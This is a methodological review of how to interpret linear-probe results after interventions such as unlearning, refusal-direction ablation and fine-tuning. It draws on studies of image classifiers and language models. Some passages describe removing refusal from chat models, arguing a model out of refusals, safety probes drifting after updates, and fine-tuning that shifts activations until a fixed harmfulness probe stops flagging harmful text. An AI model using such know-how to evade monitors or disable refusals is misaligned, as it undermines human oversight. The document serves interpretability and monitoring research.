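Unlearning research has its own version of the exclusion baseline, which is a model retrained without the forget set. Yong and colleagues removed the airplane class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They then froze each model and fitted a ten-way linear probe with the original labels, airplanes included. The probe recognised 98.2% of the airplanes in the original model and 45.1% in the retrained one. The retrained model itself never answers "airplane", but features that it learned for other classes let a linear probe pick out nearly half of them.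 (Its features were not only those of the other nine classes, since both models started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100.)

Seven unlearning methods fell between these two values. The share lost below uses the retrained model as the zero point:

| Model | Probe accuracy, airplanes | Share lost | Probe accuracy, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 0% | 98.1% |
| POUR-P | 83.4% | 28% | 98.1% |
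| Amnesiac | 74.7% | 44% | 97.5% |
| SSD | 70.2% | 53% | 97.4% |
| POUR-D | 70.2% | 53% | 96.5% |
| UNSIR | 54.2% | 83% | 23.9% |
| Boundary Shrink | 49.4% | 92% | 85.2% |
| SCRUB | 46.0% | 98% | 98.1% |
| Retrained | 45.1% | 100% | 98.3% |

Six of the seven methods had reduced the model's own accuracy on airplanes to zero or nearly zero, and Boundary Shrink had reduced it to 13.6%. By that standard POUR-P and SCRUB are equally successful, but their probe results differ. The last column is also needed because UNSIR appears to have removed most of the airplane signal, but it did so by ruining the features for every class.

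SCRUB trains a model to depart from the original on the forget set and to match it elsewhere. Its result shows that chance can be a misleading zero point. SCRUB's probe accuracy of 46.0% is only 0.9 points above the retrained model's, so removal is almost complete as far as a linear probe can detect. Measured from chance, which is 10%, removal would look only a little over half complete. Yong and colleagues give only one retrained value for the probe, so it is unclear whether the 0.9-point gap is within the normal variation between training runs. They also show that a model can match the reference on a probe and still differ from it in other ways, using a measure of how similarly two networks arrange the same images. On airplanes, pairs drawn from all ten retrained models scored between 0.78 and 0.84, while SCRUB scored only 0.52 against them.

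### A second study with a different zero point

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, removing each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn and averaging the results. Both groups used a ResNet-18, but probe accuracy on the missing class was 77.4% for Gao, Unal and colleagues' retrained models, compared with 45.1% for those of Yong and colleagues.

Several differences between the studies could explain the gap, including the choice of class, the pretraining and the way each team fitted its probes. One clue is that the probe in the study by Gao and colleagues seems to have lost some accuracy on the old classes when it was fitted to include the new one. The retrained model got 94.7% of the old classes right, but the probe on its activations got only 90.5%. In the study by Yong and colleagues, the corresponding fall was only half a point. Whatever the cause,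 a researcher can't take the zero point from another paper, even one with the same dataset and architecture.

For example, SCRUB's probe accuracy on the forgotten class was 46.0% in one study and 74.8% in the other, but it was within three points of the retrained reference in both.

The reference also changes with the amount of data removed. The last column below gives the range for the seven methods that Gao and colleagues tested, one of which was simply further training on the retain set:

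| Data removed | Original | Retrained | Seven methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one class | 94.0% | 77.4% | 61.8–92.6% |
| CIFAR-100, one class | 75.0% | 85.2% | 67.0–79.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ten classes | 75.9% | 60.9% | 62.3–74.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes | 66.1% | 30.4% | 54.7–63.8% |

The last row is the best evidence that current methods leave removable information behind. Retraining lowered probe accuracy by almost 36 points, and no other method lowered it by even a third as much. On CIFAR-10, three methods fell below the reference and four were above it. Gao and colleagues stress that probes recover close to the original accuracy after some treatments, such as training on random labels (92.5%). However, a probe would reach 77.4% on a model that had never seen the class, so only about 15 points of this accuracy are evidence of incomplete unlearning.

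When the researchers removed one class from CIFAR-100, the retrained model scored higher on average than the original. This makes the denominator in the formula negative, so the share lost is meaningless. The average covers only five choices of class, which varied a lot, so the difference may be partly noise. The original network may also score lower because it has already fitted the class's training images closely, which leaves a new probe little to learn from them about the test images that the network gets wrong. A network that never saw the class avoids this problem because it treats the class's training and test images alike.

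Pretraining can eliminate the gap in probe accuracy between models trained with and without a class. Gao and colleagues also took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 with and without one class. The probe scored 98.2% with the class and 97.7% without it, a difference smaller than the spread between classes. ImageNet also contains pictures of aircraft, dogs and trucks, so leaving a class out of the fine-tuning data removes very little. An unchanged probe score on this model would be equally likely whether or not unlearning had worked.

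A method can also push probe accuracy below the reference. Gao and colleagues modified UNSIR by tying each class's output weights to the mean activation of that class, which lowered probe accuracy on the missing CIFAR-10 class to 31.2%. They regard this as an improvement over retraining, and it may be one if the aim is to keep a capability out of reach. But if the aim is to undo the influence of certain data, the method removes too much, including features that a model would have learned without that data.

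### When retraining is too costly

Small reference models often take little compute to train. Yong and colleagues trained their ten reference models in just under an hour of total GPU time and used them to judge all seven methods. Several references are much better than one because they show how much probe accuracy varies between training runs.

For a large model, the first step is to establish whether the feature came from pretraining or fine-tuning. If it came from fine-tuning, Yong and colleagues suggest starting from the released base model and repeating only the fine-tuning, without the data that taught the feature. This takes a small fraction of the compute needed for full training, but it can't provide a zero point for anything the base model learned in pretraining.

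If the feature did come from pretraining, the next best option is to probe a checkpoint saved during training, as Reblitz-Richardson did, using one from before the model learned the feature. Such a checkpoint also lacks most of what the finished model knows about language, so the zero point will probably be too low.

Another option, suggested by Hess and colleagues' untrained task, is to keep the finished model and fit probes for several comparable features that it cannot have learned, such as the nationalities of novelists whose first books came out after its training data ended. The accuracy of these probes shows how well a probe can do with general knowledge and labelled examples alone. The comparison is only as good as the match between the features, and it is easier to trust when the language model's training data is known.

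Any reference the researcher chooses needs the same layer, labelled examples and probe settings as the edited model. The two CIFAR-10 studies show how much can go wrong when these differ.

If only chance or a random network is available as the zero point, the result can still serve as a lower bound on the loss. A zero point that is too low makes the denominator too large, so the formula understates the loss. In the invented example, the probe lost 16% of its signal measured from chance and 80% measured from the checkpoint before the task. A researcher who had only the chance value could correctly report that at least 16% was gone, but not that 84% had survived.

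## Checking that probe accuracy had room to fall

The share-lost formula depends on the difference between two accuracies. When both are near 100%, that difference can be zero even if an edit has greatly weakened the feature. Accuracy depends only on which side of the probe's boundary each test item falls, not on how far it is from the boundary, so the two classes can move much closer together before any item crosses and accuracy drops.

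### Distance between the classes

Suppose the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and the class means are a distance d apart. The best linear boundary lies halfway between them. A probe that uses it gets an item wrong only if the item lies more than d/2 from its class mean in the direction of the other class, so the error rate is

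Φ(−d/2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

An edit that reduces d from 10 to 6 could be a large deletion. If 100 coordinates with independent noise each separate the classes by one standard deviation, the total distance is √100 = 10, and deleting 64 of them reduces it to √36 = 6.

| | Before (d = 10) | After (d = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.00003% | 0.13% |
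| Expected errors in 200 test items | 0.00006 | 0.27 |
| AUROC | 1.00000 | 0.99999 |
| Accuracy with added noise | 94% | 83% |

After the edit, the probe still has a 76% chance of getting all 200 items right. AUROC does not help, because it equals 1 whenever every positive case scores above every negative one, however small the gap.

For the last row, the researcher adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 3 to the test activations. This raises the total standard deviation to √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.16 and leaves the means unchanged, so the probe's accuracy is Φ(5/3.16) before the edit and Φ(3/3.16) after it, or about 11 and 34 errors in 200.

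A larger test set also helps, but slowly. If a probe makes no errors on n items, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). For 200 items the bound is 1.5%, which is the error rate when the classes are 4.3 standard deviations apart. We therefore can't use a perfect score on 200 items to tell a distance of 10 from one of 4.3. At a distance of 6, a probe would average one error in about 740 items.

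The same rule applies to behaviour. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a test of whether a reasoning model could be argued out of refusing harmful requests. None of seven refusals changed, but this is weak evidence of firm commitment because the rule of three allows a true rate of change of up to 43%. The model also refused these requests almost every time before hearing any argument, so the test might have missed a moderate shift towards answering. In a second test with arguments of increasing strength, the strongest argument changed six of ten refusals.

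### How common ceilings are

Many probes score at or near the maximum accuracy. *RAPTOR* (2026) checked whether a flat boundary could perfectly separate the training examples for six datasets at each of 28 layers, and it could in 152 of the 168 cases. This is only weak evidence of accuracy on new examples, because a probe can fit its training examples by chance.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, also found probe accuracy at ceiling on held-out examples. Wilam followed OpenCoder-1.5B, a small language model for programming, through its training and probed it for 164 elements of Python. Each probe had to distinguish an element in its proper role, such as the "for" that opens a loop, from the same word elsewhere, such as in a comment. Wilam also recorded the margin, which is the distance of held-out prompts from the probe's decision boundary.

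| Training tokens | Median accuracy | Median margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.653 | 3.2 |
| 4.2 billion | 0.998 | 13.8 |
| 84 billion | 0.999 | 16.5 |
| 2 trillion | 0.999 | 14.8 |

Between the last two checkpoints, the margin fell for 149 of the 164 elements while the median accuracy stayed the same. Every checkpoint had new probes, and each probe's margin is in its own units, so some of the fall may come from the fitting. But a real fall of this size would not have shown up in accuracy.

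Finer labels can give a probe's accuracy more room to fall. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) found that in ResNet152, an image classifier, a probe for animals versus objects stopped improving around layer 124, while a probe for 300 separate classes kept improving until the end of the network, after layer 151. The two-way probe's accuracy therefore doesn't distinguish between the layers from 124 onwards.

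### Removing refusal from three models

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removed a single direction associated with refusing harmful requests from three chat models. The study measured how often each model refused held-out harmful requests and how well it judged 48 moral scenarios with fixed answer options, both before and after the edit. It also fitted new probes for moral content and computed the "effective dimension" of the moral subspace, the part of activation space that represents this content.

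| | OLMo-3 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 0.575 → 0 | 1.0 → 0 | 0.900 → 0.475 |
| Moral-content probe accuracy | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Effective dimension | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 |
| Moral judgment accuracy | 0.75 → 0.79 | 0.875 → 0.812 | 0.75 → 0.604 |

The probes and the dimension gave the same readings for all three models, although Llama's moral judgment had clearly worsened. Llama got seven fewer scenarios right. Qwen got three fewer and OLMo two more, and both changes were within the range of the random controls. (With only 48 scenarios, a small real loss on either model could easily go unnoticed.)

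Llama's drop was specific to the refusal direction. When Reblitz-Richardson removed random directions of the same size, judgment accuracy averaged 0.747, with a spread of 0.007, and it stayed at 0.74 even at twice the strength. Removing a direction for the assistant's tone of voice left it at 0.75. The drop from removing the refusal direction also grew with strength, from 0.083 at half strength (95% interval 0.02 to 0.17) to 0.146 at full strength (0.06 to 0.25).

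Neither internal measure was well suited to detecting this. The probes were at ceiling accuracy, possibly on very small test sets. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a related study of six kinds of moral content, used 16 test sentences for each kind and notes that a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 0.79. The labels in that study were also coarse. Its probes separated moral sentences from neutral ones, whereas the scenarios in the refusal study require a moral judgment.

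The effective dimension also has a ceiling. The related study defines it as the number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance among the directions of the six probes. The calculation first subtracts the mean direction, so the highest possible score is 5. Random directions also score 5, because they are almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Each of the five components then explains about 20% of the variance, so four are not enough to reach 90%. The model scored 5 before any training, when its probes were at chance. If the refusal study used the same measure, as its matching value suggests, a score of 5 shows that the directions have not merged, but the score would probably be 5 even if the moral content had vanished.

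Llama's worse judgment has two plausible explanations. Reblitz-Richardson's is that the removed direction carried moral content the model needed. In separate experiments, Reblitz-Richardson replaced part of the activation on one request with the matching part from a similar request and measured the effect on refusal. Restricting the swap to the moral subspace preserved 85% of the effect in Llama but only 43% in OLMo at the same layer. Restricting it to a direction for harm alone preserved 59% in Llama. Since Llama's refusals seem to depend on a broad range of moral content, its refusal direction may well contain some of that content.

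The other explanation is that the moral content survived but later layers could no longer use it properly, perhaps because the edit produced activations unlike any in training. A second experiment on OLMo shows that this kind of disturbance can happen. Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction in a different way, at only one layer, and tested the model on 100 harmful requests. The model answered 17 that it had previously refused and refused 33 that it had previously answered, in coherent text. Removing random directions changed no decisions. If the edit had only deleted a signal to refuse, refusals should have become less common.

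The controls do not favour either explanation, since under both we would expect a drop that is specific to the refusal direction and grows with the dose. The swaps make a loss of content plausible, but they measure what influences refusal, not what information remains after the edit. Both explanations could be true, because deleting one direction would remove only part of any content spread over several. It would help to train a probe on the correct answers to the scenarios, with accuracy well below 100% before the edit. If its accuracy then fell, that would be evidence of lost content, while steady accuracy would suggest that the edit disrupted how the model reads the content.

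The refusal rate has the same problem as the probes. Reblitz-Richardson notes that judgment fell before the refusal rate changed, and Llama still refused 90% of the requests at half strength. But a rate that high leaves little room to see a model becoming less inclined to refuse, so it is hard to tell whether its judgment or its inclination to refuse changed first.

### Critical noise

Reblitz-Richardson's study of OLMo-2 1B, the source of the compositional moral dataset, turns the idea of adding noise into a measure called critical noise, or "fragility". The researcher trains a probe f on clean activations at layer ℓ, then adds more and more noise to the test activations until accuracy falls below a threshold τ:

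σ*_ℓ = min{σ ∈ S : A(f_ℓ, h_ℓ + ε) < τ}, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here A is the test accuracy, τ is 0.6, and S is the set of noise levels 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. If accuracy is still at least 0.6 at the highest noise level, the layer scores 10. A low score means the encoding is fragile.

Reblitz-Richardson used critical noise to compare three versions of OLMo-2 1B, fine-tuned on different texts from an early checkpoint:

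| Fine-tuning text | Peak probe accuracy | Mean critical noise | Fragile layers (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fables and fairy tales | 0.740 | 7.38 | 6 |
| Statements such as "Stealing is wrong" | 0.750 | 5.63 | 10 |
| Darwin (non-moral control) | 0.750 | 6.94 | 7 |

The accuracies differ by one test sentence in 96, but the model trained on moral statements tolerates less noise. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this model memorised the repetitive sentence templates and relies on narrow features that noise easily disrupts. Two models can therefore have nearly the same accuracy but differ in critical noise, even when both accuracies are well below 100%, as they were here.

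The means are less precise than they look. They equal the averages obtained by scoring every fragile layer 3 and every other layer 10, which are adjacent grid points. For the moral statements, this gives (10 × 3 + 6 × 10)/16 = 5.63. The differences in the table therefore reflect only how many layers score 3 instead of 10, and the fairy tales differ from the control by just one layer.

### Limits of a coarse grid

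In the Gaussian example, accuracy falls to 0.6 when the added noise reaches 19.7 before the edit and 11.8 after it. On the five-point grid, both noise levels score 10, so the edit would appear to have no effect. But nearly equal true values of 2.9 and 3.1 would score 3 and 10.

The grid also has a floor, because a probe whose clean accuracy is already below 0.6 has a critical noise of 0.1 by definition. So early in training, some of the apparent rise in critical noise only reflects clean accuracy crossing that threshold. Reblitz-Richardson later added noise levels of 30 and 100, which raises the cap but leaves wide gaps between levels.

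A linear probe doesn't need a grid. Noise can change its answer only by moving the activation across the boundary, so only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters. Let mᵢ be the distance of test item i from the boundary, counted as negative if the probe gets the item wrong. The expected accuracy at noise level σ is then

A(σ) = (1/n) Σ Φ(mᵢ/σ),

and the critical noise is the smallest σ at which this falls to 0.6. Reblitz-Richardson's re-analysis of the fine-tuning comparison uses a closed-form calculation of this kind, with no grid and no cap.

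### Activation scale

Critical noise also depends on the size of the activations. If an edit doubles every activation, a new probe with weights half as large makes the same predictions. But the edit also doubles every margin, and so doubles the critical noise, even though the activations contain the same information as before.

In OLMo-2 1B, the root mean square (RMS) of the activations grows about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones, so a fixed amount of noise disturbs an early layer much more. The first version of Reblitz-Richardson's paper reported that late layers were 7 to 15 times as robust as early ones, but most of that difference was an effect of scale. Reblitz-Richardson found the error when rereading the paper after publication.

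The correction is to measure noise relative to the layer's RMS, either by rescaling the activations to an RMS of 1 or by dividing σ* by the RMS. This reduced the ratio between late and early layers to about 2. It also removed an apparent steady weakening of the encoding during training. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, raw critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7 while accuracy stayed near 0.95. After correction, critical noise was 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000.

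Comparing the same layer before and after an intervention does not avoid the problem, because the intervention can change the scale. In the fine-tuning comparison, activations in the model trained on moral statements were about 10% smaller than in the other two, and 15% to 20% smaller in deep layers. The closed-form re-analysis gives its critical noise both ways:

| | Moral statements | Other two texts |
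|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2.90 | 4.11 and 4.63 |
| Relative to RMS | 1.37 | 1.75 and 1.87 |

The model trained on moral statements is still the most fragile. It differs from the fairy-tale model by 1.34 in raw units (95% interval 0.24 to 2.47) and by 0.44 after correction (0.01 to 0.91), so the corrected interval only just excludes zero. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that scale accounted for about two-thirds of the gap, but that compares differences in different units, and dividing by an RMS greater than 1 shrinks all the numbers. The model trained on moral statements was 29% to 37% below the others before the correction and 22% to 27% below them after it, so in proportional terms scale explains little more than a quarter of the gap.

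Correcting critical noise for scale can push scores to the top of a capped grid, where differences between them no longer show. In the study of moral knowledge, Reblitz-Richardson compared the dense OLMo-2 1B with OLMoE, a model that sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. Mean critical noise was 5.0 for the dense model and 2.2 for OLMoE before correction, and 10.0 and 8.2 after it. Reblitz-Richardson takes this to mean that scale explains most of the difference. But 10.0 is the top of the grid, so the dense model's true value could be much higher. Reblitz-Richardson also found that probes for moral dilemmas were more fragile than probes for single kinds of moral content, with scores of 3.81 and 5.02. After correction both scored 10.0, which leaves open whether they still differ.

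RMS is also a crude measure of scale. A single coordinate accounts for 59% of the variance in the activations of Qwen2.5 7B and 32% in Llama 3.1 8B. Shrinking such a coordinate would lower the RMS and raise the corrected critical noise, even if the feature lay in other coordinates and had not changed. Rescaling each coordinate separately avoids this problem but also removes real differences between coordinates. Researchers should therefore report both the raw and corrected critical noise, and check whether a few coordinates dominate the RMS.

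Critical noise also doesn't measure how much noise the model itself is subject to. In the Gaussian example, an activation still identifies its class with 99.9% accuracy after the edit, so a researcher could report that the edit weakened the encoding, but not that it erased the feature.

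## Comparing the original probe with a refitted one

After an intervention, a researcher can apply the original probe unchanged or refit it on activations from the changed model. The original probe tests whether the model still encodes the feature along the same direction and on the same sides of the same boundary. The refitted probe tests whether the changed model has any linear encoding of the feature, so the two can disagree completely. Yong and colleagues and Gao and colleagues refitted their probes, so their scores don't show whether the original encoding survived.

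### Shift, rotation and reversal

Suppose two equally common classes have means at −5 and +5 along the original probe's direction, with a standard deviation of 1. The probe has its boundary at 0 and misclassifies about three in ten million examples.

An edit then moves every activation by −12 along that direction. The means are now −17 and −7, so the original probe puts everything in the negative class and its accuracy drops to 50%. A refitted probe places its boundary at −12 and stays near 100%, because the classes are still 10 apart.

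Now suppose the edit swaps the two means instead. The refitted probe doesn't notice, because fitting simply reverses the sign of its weights. The original probe gets almost every item wrong. A later layer that reads the old direction, and whose weights the edit left alone, now gets the opposite signal: harmful requests look harmless to it, and harmless ones look harmful. (If the edit also retrained the later layers, they may have adapted.)

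An edit can also rotate the vector between the class means by an angle θ, into a dimension the original probe doesn't use. The distance between the means along the old direction then shrinks from 10 to 10 cos θ, while the spread stays the same.

| Edit | Means on the old direction | Original probe: accuracy | Original probe: AUROC | Refitted probe: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5, +5 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
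| Shift by −12 | −17, −7 | 50% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Rotation by 60° | −2.5, +2.5 | 99.4% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Rotation by 90° | 0, 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 100% |
| Swap | +5, −5 | 0% | 0.00 | 100% |
| Difference removed | 0, 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |

AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the items, so a shift common to both classes leaves it unchanged. If the original probe has 50% accuracy but an AUROC of 1.00, it only needs a new threshold. An AUROC far below chance suggests a reversal. But the original probe gives the same results whether the feature has been rotated by 90° or completely removed, so distinguishing these cases requires refitting.

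### When both probes stay stable

If neither probe loses accuracy, the model probably still encodes the feature much as before, although its activations may have moved a lot. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The prompts came from XSTest, where both kinds of request contain alarming words. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: a chat model and a reasoning model distilled by fine-tuning on text written by a stronger model.

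The direction from the mean safe prompt to the mean unsafe prompt had turned by 17° to 35°, yet the original probes' AUROC, which was between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Refitted probes outperformed the original ones on all eight successors, but by at most 0.033.

The rotation did little damage because it preserved most of the separation between the classes. For two Gaussian classes with equal, round spreads and means d standard deviations apart, AUROC = Φ(d/√2). On the distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B, the refitted probe's AUROC of 0.930 corresponds to d = 2.09. A rotation of 35.1° leaves 82% of that distance (cos 35.1° = 0.82), which gives the original probe an expected AUROC of 0.886, compared with an actual 0.897. Across the four distilled models, the original probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the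 angles. This may be because part of each rotation was in directions that have little weight in the probe, though the error margins are wide.

AUROC can stay stable even when a probe's scores shift. Tsatsos also tested the probes on harmless requests that sound dangerous. At the default threshold, the original probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of them on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. On the same test set, AUROC changed by at most 0.042. The scores had apparently moved towards "unsafe" without much change in their order.

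### When only the original probe falls

If the original probe gets worse but a refitted one doesn't, that suggests the encoding moved. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this on two chat models, with probes for four safety-related properties and twelve kinds of update. Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, reduced the original probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, did so in 43%, and LoRA on a quantized model in 54%. Duan refitted probes in 42 cases, recovering a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Either the directions turned or different inputs moved by different amounts, since a uniform shift would leave AUROC unchanged.

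Duan also repaired the original probes without labels. Duan ran both models on the same prompts, fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, where success meant recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or reaching 0.70. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations failed.

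Duan takes this as evidence of drift rather than erasure. That is probably right for most of the cases, but the repair is weaker evidence than it looks. The map is trained to predict the old activations, which contain the feature, from the new ones. Even if an edit had erased the feature, the map could still partly rebuild it from anything that correlates with it, such as the wording of the prompt. A refitted probe has the same weakness, so both methods need a reference model to show what they would recover if the feature were gone.

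Duan could partly predict which original probes would fail. Statistical models that used only information available before the update, such as the type of update, the probe's layer and the probe's original accuracy, predicted the change in AUROC with a rank correlation of 0.67 to 0.72. They were tested on updates, monitored properties and language models absent from their training data. More fine-tuning did not consistently do more damage. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also used XSTest, and found that standard probes lost 8.1 points after Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on 256 examples of refusals. In Duan's study, the XSTest probes were the most stable of the four kinds, with large drops in only 7.9% of cases. Tsatsos's probes still worked after distillation on about 800,000 examples. On Qwen2.5-7B, probes that used each activation's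 similarity to a set of anchor examples, instead of its coordinates, lost only 0.1 to 1.2 points on average, which suggests that the activations had mostly kept their positions relative to one another.

### When the refitted probe falls

If both probes' scores fall, the changed model has less linearly readable information at that layer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The original probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the score of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell from 0.864 to 0.792. The paper warns against treating the refitted probes' loss of 0.072 as erasure and the remaining 0.078 as rotation. One reason is that a refitted linear probe can also lose accuracy when the model starts to encode the same information nonlinearly.

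*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes both patterns. In the first, retrained probes also lose accuracy, and the paper concludes that the information is gone, although the result shows only that the kind of probe tested can't recover it. In the second, probe performance falls to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, but an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) restores it in all nine cases.

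The remaining combination, in which the original probe's accuracy holds steady but the refitted probe's accuracy falls, should be rare, because the original probe is itself a linear classifier that the fitting procedure could have chosen. When it does occur, the likely causes are too few training examples, too much regularisation, or test data unlike the training data.

In a mild example from Tsatsos's results, the refitted probe on the chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher than the original on XSTest (0.899 to 0.872) but lower on prompts from another source (0.735 to 0.763). Both probes were trained on XSTest, and the refitted one may have relied more on cues peculiar to that set. Such a result is a reason to check the fitting before drawing any conclusion about the model.

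### A large movement with one mean missing

Tang and Khanna's study of unlearning deceptive behaviour shows why the class means matter. They asked the model each question in two conditions. In the pressured condition, the system prompt either told the model that its goal was to agree with the user, who stated a wrong answer, or gave it a persona with a reason to misstate a fact. In the neutral condition, the model got the question alone or with a generic assistant prompt.

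After the treatment, refitted probes still separated the two conditions with at least 93% accuracy. At layer 8, the direction from the neutral mean to the pressured mean turned by only about 28° on QwQ and 18° on R1 (cosines of 0.88 and 0.95). At layer 56, the pressured prompts' mean projection on the old direction changed sign on both models, from +176 to −171 on QwQ and from +210 to −126 on R1.

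The change of sign looks like the swap in the invented example. But zero on this axis is the origin of activation space, which need not lie midway between the two conditions. The interpretation depends on the neutral mean, which Tang and Khanna do not give. On QwQ, for instance:

- If the neutral mean went from 0 to −347, both conditions shifted by the same amount and their order is unchanged.
- If it stayed at 0, the order reversed.
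- If it was −171 throughout, the pressured prompts moved onto the neutral ones, and the refitted probe must be using another direction.

The refitted accuracies are compatible with all three. The last would fit the treatment's aim of making pressured responses match neutral ones.

Tang and Khanna call the movement a late-layer "counter-shift" and suggest that a few training steps can cancel it, which would explain why the deception returned so quickly. Their explanation is plausible, and measuring the projections again after the deception returned would test it.

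### Crossing two models with two probes

When a researcher refits a probe, its scores can change because the activations moved or because the probe did. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, separated these effects with a two-by-two design. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as each of 30 characters, such as Charles Darwin. The original probe had learned to distinguish true statements from false ones in the untuned model, and they refitted it on each tuned model with the same training statements. They then scored 14,400 other statements with every combination of model and probe. The table gives the mean score, w·h + b, where higher means "true":

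| | Original probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.891 | −1.317 |
| Fine-tuned model | −1.242 | −1.606 |

Scores in the same column come from the same probe applied to different models, and scores in the same row come from different probes applied to the same activations. With the original probe, fine-tuning lowered the mean score by 0.351. Refitting the probe on the fine-tuned model lowered the mean by a further 0.364. A researcher who compared only the original probe on the original model with the refitted probe on the fine-tuned model would find a drop of 0.715 and might attribute all of it to the change in the model, although about half came from the change in the probe.

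The design also gives an interaction, which measures how much the effect of fine-tuning depends on the probe. It would be zero if the probes differed only in their offset b. The interaction was 0.062, about a fifth of the average effect of either the model or the probe.

These means combine true and false statements, so a lower mean doesn't show that the two groups' scores moved closer together. The refitted probes matched the original probe's accuracy of about 0.96, and the cosine between their weights and the original's was about 0.97, an angle of 14°. Role-play training therefore seems to have changed the level of the scores much more than the encoding of truth.

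Sturgeon and colleagues found far larger rotations under emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave broadly. They measured how far false statements denying historical atrocities moved from the average false statement (0) towards the average true one (1):

| Model | Cosine between probes | Movement, refitted probe | Movement, original probe |
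|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

Both probes show movement towards "true", but on Qwen 3 8B the original probe measures more than three times as much movement as the refitted one. The original probe's scale was fixed before the training, so its measurement includes any shift common to all statements. The refitted probe's scale is set from each model's own true and false means, which removes any common shift.

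A probe's scale can matter as much as its direction. Sturgeon and colleagues also gave Llama a more intensive kind of character training and measured the gap between falsehoods that a character's era believed and falsehoods it rejected. The gap was 0.04 with the original probe and its original scale, but 0.39 with the same direction and a scale based on the trained model's true and false means. They attribute the lower figure to calibration. But a shift common to both groups would cancel out of the gap, so the scale must have changed. True and false statements had apparently moved much closer together along the old direction, perhaps to about a tenth of their former distance. Reporting the class means would have made this substantial change in the encoding obvious.

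### How to read the angle between probes

Training against a probe can produce even larger rotations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned models to lower a harmfulness probe's score. When the researchers kept refitting the probe during training, its direction turned by up to about 90°. When they kept the probe fixed, it failed because of a shift, much as in the invented example. Harmful and benign activations moved together across the probe's boundary until it no longer flagged harmful text, but the two classes remained separable.

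Even a 90° angle between the two probes does not prove that the feature has left the old direction, because two perpendicular directions may both carry it and each probe may use a different one. Smaller angles need to be compared with a baseline, because fine-tuning rotates many directions at once. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Under distillation, most of them rotated about as much as the safety direction, and the one for prompt length rotated further. A rotation of 30° to 35° was therefore not unusual in these models.

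Two probes fitted to different activations rarely have the same weights, even when the underlying direction is the same, so some of the difference between an original probe and a refitted one comes from the fitting itself. The angles between Tsatsos's original probes and those refitted on the distilled models were about 40° to 48°, although the directions between the class means had turned by only 30° to 35°. Fitting two probes to separate halves of the data from the unchanged model would show how much of an angle comes from fitting alone.

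The angle also depends on the units. Probes often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation in their own model, which puts the two sets of weights in different units. Without scaling, a few very large coordinates can dominate the angle. On one pair of models, Tsatsos's cosines between the directions of the class means ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which prompts were left out. Dividing both models' activations by the original model's standard deviations gave much steadier values.

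### What to report

A study should report both probes' accuracy and AUROC on the changed model, with the same layer, labelled examples and settings for each. It should give the angle between the probes in common units, next to the angle between two probes fitted to the unchanged model. It should also give both class means along the original direction, before and after the intervention, along with the spread within each class. (If the intervention deletes the original probe's direction, that probe falls to chance by construction, and only the refitted one is informative.)

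When the original probe fails, an intermediate step that takes little compute is to keep its direction and refit only the threshold. If that restores the accuracy, the activations shifted. If it doesn't, the class means along the old direction show whether the classes reversed order or moved closer together.

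## Testing whether an ablation removed the information or one copy of it

Deleting a probe's own direction always reduces that probe to chance, so researchers often look at the model's behaviour instead. They conclude that the model needed the feature if task accuracy drops, and that it didn't use the feature if accuracy stays the same. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the feature, but the activations may contain other copies of it.

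### Two copies of one feature

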